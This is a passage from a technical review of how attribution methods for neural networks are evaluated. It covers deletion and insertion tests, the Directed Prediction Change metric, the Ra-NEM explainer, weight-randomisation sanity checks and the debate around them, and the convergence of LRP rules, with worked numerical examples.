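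Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose four words have the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.41. To keep an expected 60% of the words, we set α = 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. These average 0.6, and the words' ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. An ordinary deletion test doesn't need the correction because it removes the same number of features for every method.

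When the number of words was held equal, random scores fell to last place in average sufficiency on both language models tested, Llama and Mistral-7B. In average comprehensiveness, however, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, came first on both models, but on one of them its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions with unusually large scores. On one set of film-review sentences, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed at least half of the words. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the model needs context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The altered texts are also still unnatural, since the model never saw zeroed word vectors in training.

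### When a score means a local change

Deletion tests treat each score as a comparison between the input and the baseline, so they don't fairly test scores that describe the effect of a small change. For example, let f(x) = 2x, with x = −1 and a baseline of 0. The gradient is 2, which correctly indicates that raising x raises the output. Deleting x raises it from −1 to 0, so the output rises from −2 to 0. Under the test, deleting a feature with a positive score should lower the output, so this rise counts as an error.

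Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, fix this by accounting for both the sign of the score and the direction in which the replacement moves the feature. The explanation gets credit if the output moves in the direction the score predicts. In the example, the gradient predicts a rise and the output rises, so the gradient passes.

The main alternative for local explanations is a metric called Infidelity. It adds random noise to the input, uses the scores to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared prediction error. The results vary with the random noise, so a reliable estimate takes many runs. On skin-lesion images, Infidelity needed 640 model evaluations and took 4,925 seconds on average. The Directed Prediction Change needed 40 evaluations, took 594 seconds, and involved no randomness.

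The two metrics agree only partly. Low Infidelity and high Directed Prediction Change are both good, so the correlation between them should be negative. It ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 across four models, two for skin lesions and two for credit records. Iselborn and colleagues separately analysed LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. For LIME's many settings, the correlation ranged from −0.83 to +0.70. Where it was positive, settings that scored better on one metric tended to score worse on the other. The researchers attribute some of these conflicts to flaws in Infidelity, which, for example, ranked LIME explanations with near-zero scores for every feature below explanations that were actively wrong. That criticism is fair, but it means that Directed Prediction Change, though faster to compute, can rank explanations differently from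 Infidelity.

SHAP's results depend heavily on whether the ordinary or directed version of the test is used. Iselborn and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the ordinary deletion test rates certain baseline methods as optimal, including DeepLiftSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. The gradient did little better than random numbers on this test, although a linear model's gradient describes exactly how the output responds to each input. The directed version ranked the gradient first and, on the credit records, often rated DeepLiftSHAP below random numbers. The scores from both methods were correct, but the methods define a score differently.

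### Training an explainer on the test itself

Once researchers accept a test as the measure of faithfulness, they can optimise for it directly, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a second network, the explainer, to a frozen image classifier. The explainer takes the classifier's internal activations as input and outputs a score for each pixel. During training, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scored pixels, and replaces the others with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the explainer to raise the classifier's probability for the original class. The average of this probability over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve.

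Møller and colleagues trained explainers for four classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. They measured faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.343 for Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP. They did not test LRP. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE. It took about 0.004 seconds per explanation, while RISE took nearly 13 seconds.

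A high score won this way could reflect faithfulness or only a good fit to the test. Cai and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang (2024), who showed that optimising a deletion test can produce sequences of deletions that change the prediction a lot without describing how the model behaves. Møller and colleagues therefore ran several other tests, and Ra-NEM did well on all of them:

- *Smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.* On ResNet-50, Ra-NEM's ranking needed to remove 16.8% of the input, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients.
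- *Sensitivity to noise.* Ra-NEM's explanations changed the least when the researchers added slight noise to the image, with a score of 0.152. The next best method scored 0.189.
- *Randomised weights.* After the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, the new explanations had a rank correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones, so the explanations do depend on the classifier.
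- *Other fills.* On one classifier, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with black, noise and blur alike.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The smallest-deletion test also uses a black fill, so it closely resembles what Ra-NEM was trained on. All three fills in the last comparison appeared in its training too, and Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur. Low sensitivity to noise shows only that an explanation is stable, since a heatmap that never changed would score perfectly. The randomisation result was close to guaranteed. The explainer receives the image only through the classifier's activations, so scrambling the classifier's weights changes the explainer's output whether or not it was faithful before. Møller and colleagues themselves call this result unsurprising.

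Ra-NEM shows that a network can learn to predict, for new images, which pixels keep a classifier's output high under these fills. If faithfulness means only this, the high score is direct evidence of it. The score doesn't show how much each pixel contributed, since Møller and colleagues state that only the order of Ra-NEM's scores has meaning. It also doesn't show that the classifier relied on the same pixels when given the intact photograph. A more demanding check would use a fill not used in the training, or a classifier built to rely on a known feature.

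## Should an explanation change when the network's weights are randomised?

Unlike deletion tests, which alter the input, the randomisation test keeps the same photograph and replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. It then compares the explanations from before and after. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and argued that methods which fail it are unfit for tasks such as debugging a model.

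A network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data. If a heatmap looks the same with the learned weights and with random ones, it can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture. The edge detector uses no network, yet its outline of a bird may look like a good explanation of the label "bird".

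### How the test works and which methods failed

The main version, called cascading randomisation, starts at the output:

1. Compute the explanation of one class score for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and explain the same class score again.
3. Keep that change, randomise the next layer down, and continue to the first layer.
4. At every stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

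Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and gives 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones.

On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and SSIM stayed high, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The researchers tested LRP only with the ε rule and only on handwritten digits, and did not test SHAP.

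Their most striking example was a network that estimates a child's age from X-rays of bones. Its Guided Backpropagation maps were almost impossible to tell apart from those of a network with completely random weights. However, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical when early layers changed, so the example may overstate the failure. In that paper's corrected runs, Guided Backpropagation still gave the same map after the last layer was randomised.

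Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test, which shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise these labels, because they have no real link to the images. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, we couldn't use it to learn how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Gradients changed substantially in this test, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

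Sixt and colleagues extended the first test to more LRP rules, using 200 ImageNet photographs. Basic LRP's explanations changed when they randomised the weights, as expected, since the method is nearly equivalent to gradient × input. Explanations from the α1β0 rule and other common αβ settings barely changed, with an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights. The researchers attribute this to information from the later layers being lost as relevance passes backward. They exempt black-box methods such as Kernel SHAP, whose explanations always reflect weight changes that alter the network's outputs. The test therefore mostly challenges methods with special backward-pass rules, such as LRP.

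### The disagreement with deletion tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods. Five of the six researchers had worked on the original LRP paper and so had a stake in the outcome, but we can check most of their arguments directly.

One study first ran deletion and randomisation tests on three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test replaced the 30 highest-scored patches, one after another, with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test. In the randomisation test, the gradient methods did well, while Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly.

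This reversal shows that the tests measure different things, but it doesn't show that the deletion test is right. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs usually contain objects of only one class, so a map that merely finds the object could do well in a deletion test even if it looked the same for every class the network can predict. Binder and colleagues also concede that deletion tests are imperfect. They rely mainly on two arguments about the randomisation test.

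### Why noise gets a good score

The first argument concerns SSIM. For a patch in two maps with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c, the formula is

SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + C) / (m₁² + m₂² + C)] · [(2c + D) / (v₁ + v₂ + D)]

where C and D are small constants. The covariance is positive when the two maps tend to be high in the same places, and zero when they are unrelated. With zero covariance, the second factor shrinks to D / (v₁ + v₂ + D), which is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration confirms this. They compared gradient maps with pure noise and found an average SSIM of 0.00027. They took this to show that high values are meaningful, but it also shows that low values are easy to get.

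Noise can also hide a failure. Suppose two methods both produce a pattern with variance 1 that does not change when we randomise the weights. The first method shows only this pattern, so its SSIM is 1. The second adds independent noise with variance 3 to each map. Its maps have a covariance of 1 and variances of 4, so if the means are equal and the constants negligible, its SSIM is 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.25. The second method looks much more sensitive to the weights, although the only difference is the noise. This matters because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise.

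### Why some of the map should survive

The second argument is that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. We can write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g is the part with random weights. If φ doesn't respond to a feature, that feature can't affect the output whatever weights g has, so a faithful method must give it a score of about zero both before and after randomisation.

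For example, let the lower layer compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), with no connection to x₃. At the input (3, 1, 5), these two neurons have the values 4 and 2. If the learned output weights are 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and the gradient × input scores are (4.5, 0.5, 0). Replacing these weights with random values of −1 and 0.5 changes the output to −3 and the scores to (−1.5, −1.5, 0). The first two scores change, but the score for x₃ is zero whatever the output weights are. In a photograph with large areas that have no effect on the lower layers' output, these zeros alone make the maps from before and after randomisation look alike.

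Binder and colleagues illustrate this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five random seeds. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed visible. LRP maps of the activity at layer 12 had a similar pattern.

They also prove that strongly active neurons are likely to keep dominating when the weights are random. Suppose two groups of neurons are equally large, but one is ten times as active as the other. When the strong group raises the next neuron's sum, their formula gives the weak group only about a 3% chance of raising it by more. That chance rises to 25% if there are 100 weak neurons for every strong one.

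Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Randomising one layer then leaves a second path intact. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has many skip connections, and compared the 1,000 class scores before and after. For the three images they show, the old and new scores were significantly correlated. After they randomised a layer near the output, the LRP map also stayed largely the same. LRP can separate the contributions of the two paths, and only the contribution through the random weights had changed much. Since the network's behaviour had changed only partly, a faithful map should have done the same.

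These arguments justify some similarity, but not every failure. The skip-connection result concerns one randomised layer at a time, and VGG-16 has no skip connections. The argument about ignored features explains why scores of zero stay at zero, but not why the other features' scores should keep the same proportions. In the small example, their ratio changed from 9:1 to 1:1. The argument also weakens as the cascade reaches the first layers, because no learned lower layers remain.

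### Signs, black pixels and the choice of task

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether we keep the signs of the scores. *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) examined the test on handwritten digits, in reply to an early version of Adebayo and colleagues' work. That early version had taken absolute values and found a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the maps from trained and randomised networks.

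Much of this correlation came from the background. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives them a score of zero for any network. Two maps that share that many zeros have a high rank correlation even if their other scores are unrelated. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The rest comes from multiplying by the pixel's value, which tends to give bright pixels large scores with any weights. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image had a correlation of 0.42. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

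Whether the test should compare signed or unsigned scores depends on what people will see. If a program displays only the size of each score, the unsigned comparison is appropriate, and the display can mislead. If it shows positive scores in red and negative ones in blue, the test should keep the signs. Sundararajan and Taly also found that the sum of the scores approached zero as they randomised the network, because the class score fell. Scaling each heatmap to the same range hides this change.

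Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much multiplying by the input affects the result. On images, Integrated Gradients without this multiplication had about half the SSIM of the ordinary version. They expect the same effect for gradient × input and Grad-SHAP, because both also multiply by the input. When they tested the language model BERT on film-review sentences, both versions of Integrated Gradients passed, with similarities near zero. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list cancels most of the input's pattern. The same method can therefore seem insensitive to randomisation on images but sensitive to it on text.

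Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the usual choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it. A random network may also respond to the digit, so the two maps can agree even if the method works perfectly.

They therefore built tasks in which the trained network has to focus on something a random one would not. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. Both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. Guided Backpropagation passed in these examples, which the researchers judged by eye.

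Yona and Greenfeld's result is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network to some extent, but it doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues' result. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with one whose layers were all random, so a method could be sensitive to differences in the early layers but not in the last one.

### Repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the weight-randomisation test. Two of the four researchers had also worked on Binder and colleagues' critique.

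The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. It also randomises from the first layer upward, so no learned lower layers remain to preserve the old pattern. In the earlier example with noise of variance 3, averaging 50 independent copies would cut the variance to 0.06 and raise the SSIM from 0.25 to about 0.94, exposing the failure that the noise had hidden.

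In the experiments, gradient methods lost some of their advantage, while LRP's α1β0 rule and Guided Backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes the entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy, (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before. If 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomising spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and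 the result is about 3.3. Pure noise is equally complex before and after, so its result is near zero instead of excellent.

This version has its own weakness, because the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image. If randomising the network moved all the relevance from a dog to the sky without changing the distribution of scores, the result would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

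Hedström and colleagues ranked ten attribution methods with the original test and with Efficient MPRT, and the two rankings differed strongly. Guided Backpropagation, for example, moved above plain gradients and SmoothGrad under Efficient MPRT. No method was best throughout, and in some settings LRP's ε rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random scores. They also rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. Averaged over their 16 settings, the original test scored 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65, so the gains are modest and the new versions are still far from perfectly reliable.

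All ten methods tested changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so they all pass if the test is only whether the weights matter at all. But randomising the early layers first, or every layer at once, can hide the defect that Sixt and colleagues found. A method that ignores the last layers but responds to the early ones will still produce a different map as soon as the early layers change. Randomising the last layers first is a poor way to rank methods, but it is better for checking whether an explanation reflects the layers that choose between classes.

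### How researchers use the test now

Recent papers differ in how far they address these criticisms. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises layers from the top down, as in the original procedure, and takes the absolute value of the rank correlation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT on satellite and aerial images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers in several orders. For the first layer, it reports a rank correlation of 0.09 from the top down and 0.30 from the bottom up.

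*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection. In its test, the output of a completely randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on the image patches, so Kernel SHAP gave every patch the same score. The paper counts such a flat map as having zero similarity to the original, which is reasonable because no patch is important to a network whose output doesn't depend on the patches.

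The choice of similarity measure can still decide the outcome. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image transformer and compared the explanations in several ways. Lower values indicate more sensitivity to the weights:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own explanations | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
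| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Integrated Gradients is by far the most sensitive method when measured by cosine similarity, and RISE hardly responds at all. In the other two columns, the order is nearly reversed. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps in which every score is positive and about the same size. For example, the scores (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity above 0.99 even though their order is reversed. The paper warns about this effect but still describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive on every measure, which is inconsistent with its own results.

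*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting networks, has a better design. It randomises all the weights with five different seeds and adds control comparisons, including one between each explanation and the input. That comparison can reveal whether two explanations look alike only because both resemble the input.

### When a failure counts

Failing the randomisation test can rule a method out for a particular purpose if the network's output changed, the map stayed nearly identical, and the comparison used the scores in the form people will see. The α1β0 rule on VGG-16 comes close to meeting all three conditions. Randomising the last layer replaces the weights that turn the network's internal features into class scores, yet the map keeps almost the same pattern. Sometimes all its signs flip together, which Sixt and colleagues count as no change because a flip of the whole map gives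 no information about which pixels matter most. Such a map is unsuitable for explaining why the network preferred one class to another. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, where Sixt and colleagues suggest that local, low-level features may be enough.

A moderate similarity, such as an SSIM of 0.4, doesn't justify rejecting a method, because ignored background, skip connections or multiplication by the input could produce it even when the explanation is faithful.

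Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, and even random noise would pass them. A small change to a method can also be enough for it to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient × input and LRP pass by comparing the scores for all labels instead of using only the chosen label. This change may have improved the maps, but passing alone doesn't show that it did.

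The test also can't rank the methods that pass. Binder and colleagues conclude that it should be used only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomising the weights affects the explanation, which fits the evidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges their objections but still treats its methods' unusually low similarity scores, including SSIM, as a sign that the methods reflect the model's actual decision process. Low scores can't support that conclusion, because even an uninformative explanation can change completely when the weights are randomised, and a faithful one should sometimes stay partly the same.

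## Which LRP rules should be used, and do they ignore the last layers?

LRP's α1β0 rule did badly in the randomisation test because its maps barely changed when the last layer's weights were randomised. Basic LRP passed, but practitioners rarely use it in every layer of a deep image classifier because the maps are too noisy to read. Most combine several rules instead, though these combinations can also miss much of what the last layers do.

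### Noisy maps or maps that ignore the class

In a ReLU network, basic LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input. The network is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient jumps where two regions meet. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with max(x₁, x₂), written as a small ReLU network. Gradient × input gives (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at the input (1, 1.01), so all the credit moves from one feature to the other even though the inputs are almost identical. The α1β0 rule gives (0.51, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51), which in this example equal the Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

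Depth adds to the noise because basic LRP can inflate the scores at every layer. Suppose a neuron's two products are 3 and −1, so their sum is 2. Basic LRP passes 1.5 times the neuron's relevance to one input and −0.5 times to the other. These scores still add up to the neuron's relevance, but their absolute values add up to twice as much. If this doubling happened at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, the sum of absolute values could grow by a factor of up to 8,192. Most of these large scores would cancel, leaving a map speckled with red and blue.

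The α1β0 rule avoids this because the shares it passes down are never negative and always add up to 1. Its maps are smooth, but they hardly depend on the class being explained. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows an example with a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. With α1β0 in every layer of VGG-16, the maps for "dog" and "cat" highlight the same areas.

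### The composite recipe

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the combination of rules that LRP users had gradually adopted, and were the first to measure its benefit:

| Part of the network | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | Basic LRP, or the ε rule with a small ε | Keeps evidence for and against the chosen class |
| Convolutional layers | αβ rule, with α = 1 or 2 | Limits the noise |
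| Input layer | Flat rule | Smooths the final map |

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values and weights. If a neuron has a relevance of 9 and nine input pixels, each pixel gets 1, even if some of them have zero weight. This makes the map smoother but less accurate at the level of single pixels. Using the rule in more of the lower layers makes the map coarser, until it shows only roughly where the evidence is.

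To test the recipe, the researchers measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. They also divided this share by the fraction of the image that the box covers, which gives small objects more weight. If a box covers 20% of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, the unweighted score is 0.6 and the weighted score is 3. A uniform map always has a weighted score of 1.

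They used CaffeNet, an older image classifier, on about 10,000 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, and VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Pascal VOC, weighted | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at the input | 2.598 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Basic LRP throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
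| Guided Backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| α1β0 throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

Basic LRP scores higher than α1β0 on Pascal VOC but lower on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute basic LRP's weak ImageNet score to network depth, counting 21 layers in VGG-16 and 13 in CaffeNet. The problem with α1β0 on Pascal VOC is that many photographs contain objects of several classes, and the rule tends to highlight all of them.

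The composite has a clear lead on Pascal VOC but a much less secure one on ImageNet. Without the weighting, its best version scores only 0.714 on ImageNet against 0.710 for Guided Backpropagation, and the version with α = 1 scores below both Guided Backpropagation and plain α1β0. A map can score well on ImageNet just by finding the object, as in deletion tests, so Pascal VOC is a better test of whether the map depends on the class.

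The box score is also valid only if the network bases its decision on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by replacing either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. For boxes of the same size, covering the object lowered the correct class's score more than covering the surroundings did, especially when the object was small. This shows that the object usually matters more than the background, but not how much relevance belongs inside the box. If 30% of the evidence comes from the background, a map with 95% of its relevance on the object is wrong, yet it gets a higher box score than a correct map with 70%.

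Montavon and colleagues describe a real example of this problem from the Pascal VOC dataset. An older, non-neural classifier recognised horses mostly by a copyright tag found on many of the horse photographs.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

LRP's backward step through a layer multiplies the relevance scores from the layer above by a matrix. Each column lists the shares that one neuron passes down. Under the α1β0 rule, no entry is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The layers near the output determine the starting vector, so in the limit they can change only the heatmap's overall scale or sign. Heatmaps are usually rescaled before display, which removes the difference in scale.

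A network with two neurons per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to one neuron below and 40% to the other, so that the matrix is [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]] at every layer. We start with all the relevance on the first neuron for "cat" and all of it on the second for "dog":

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Difference in each entry |
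|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | 0.00032 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to a fifth of its previous size. After five layers, the two maps look identical, even though the starting vectors were opposites.

The convergence depends on layers mixing relevance from different neurons. If each neuron passed all its relevance to its own separate neuron in the layer below, the matrix would be [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and the difference would stay at 1. The theorem excludes such cases, in which the columns of the limiting matrix have no inputs in common. Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly than fully connected ones because each neuron draws on only a small patch. This fits earlier advice from Montavon and colleagues to use few fully connected layers, because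 LRP spreads relevance over too many neurons in them.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close they come to the limit. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with several sets of random numbers, passed each set backward, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the methods with modified backward rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were basic LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method, while an αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for α1β0 was within a millionth of 1.

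When the researchers explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the converging methods gave almost the same map, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8.

### How much the composite restores

Composite LRP uses a signed rule in the fully connected layers, so the relevance reaching the convolutional layers depends on the class. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that its maps changed when they randomised the last layers. But the convergence began again as soon as the αβ rule applied. The last layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but not change which details stood out within an area.

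*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) compares this to scaling a fixed map on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can adjust 64 areas of the image. Such a map could show whether "cat" depends more on the left or the right of the photograph, but it would be poor evidence that the network relied on the cat's whiskers rather than its eyes if both fell in the same area.

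The composite works less well on ResNet-50. The network has only one fully connected layer, so the signed rule acts on just that layer. The step before it averages each feature over the whole image, which sends the same gradient to every position. The last convolutional stage has only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across most of the image. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the composite does not fix the convergence in ResNet-50.

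The result is less severe on a smaller network of the same type. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) compared the maps for the original class and a random one. A score near 1 means that the two maps look almost the same. On ResNet-18, α1β0 scored 0.97, but a composite with α1β0 in the convolutional layers scored 0.70. On VGG-16, the scores were 1.00 and 0.57. The composite therefore recovers a good deal of class information, though less on ResNet-18 than on VGG-16.

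*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) confirms the problem for rules that act throughout the network. In its tests on VGG-16, every rule except basic LRP ranked the pixels almost the same for the predicted class and for the runner-up. Its tests of deleting and keeping pixels still favoured these rules because their maps covered the object.

Tests with marked objects can also fail to reveal that a map depends little on the class. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a network answered questions about computer-generated scenes, and α1β0 highlighted the objects each question was about. This seemed to contradict the convergence result. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed when the question changed, but did not visibly change when LRP was used to explain a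 wrong answer to the same question. The question enters this network alongside the image features, so it changes the activations that LRP uses in its backward pass. The maps showed which part of the image the network used to answer the question, but not why it answered "cube" rather than "sphere".

### Negative relevance and the γ rule

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method needs negative relevance to avoid the convergence. DeepLIFT, which explains how each neuron's value differs from its value on a reference input, avoids it by tracking positive and negative relevance separately and letting negative weights move relevance from one track to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. The original method's success is less surprising because Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with a reference input of zero is equivalent to ε-rule LRP in ReLU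 networks without biases.

Negative shares can keep two classes apart, but they also bring back the noise. The neuron with products 3 and −1 gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5. If every layer has the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], the difference between "cat" and "dog" doubles at each layer and reaches 32 after five layers, instead of 0.00032. Adding some negative relevance is not always enough to prevent convergence. In Sixt and colleagues' experiments, the common setting α = 2 and β = 1 still converged, and settings large enough to prevent convergence gave rather noisy maps.

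The γ rule offers a gradual compromise. It increases the weight of positive products without dropping the negative ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

The γ rule is basic LRP when γ = 0 and approaches α1β0 as γ grows. For max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), the scores for x₁ and x₂ are (3, −1) with γ = 0, (2.4, −0.4) with γ = 1, and (2, 0) in the limit.

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* derives how much the rule can inflate the scores. If c is the size of a neuron's negative products divided by that of its positive ones, the total size of the relevance grows at that neuron by a factor of

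1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

In the example, c is 1/3, so the factor is 2 with γ = 0 and 1.4 with γ = 1. Over 13 such layers, raising γ from 0 to 1 reduces the largest possible growth from a factor of 8,192 to about 79. This explains why even a moderate γ makes maps much cleaner.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, also brings LRP closer to Shapley values in practice. The small example shows why this can happen and why no single γ is correct. At (3, 1), γ = 2/3 gives exactly the Shapley values, (2.5, −0.5), but at (3, 2), where the Shapley values are (2, −1), matching them takes γ = 1/3.

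Some later composites therefore use the γ rule instead of the αβ rule. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests a composite that uses the ε rule in the fully connected layers and γ values from 0 to 0.25 in most of the convolutional layers. A very large γ reproduces α1β0, so switching to the γ rule doesn't guarantee that the map will depend on the class.

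### Reading the maps as information used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that maps from methods such as α1β0 and Guided Backpropagation show which information from the input the network uses, not how much each pixel contributes.

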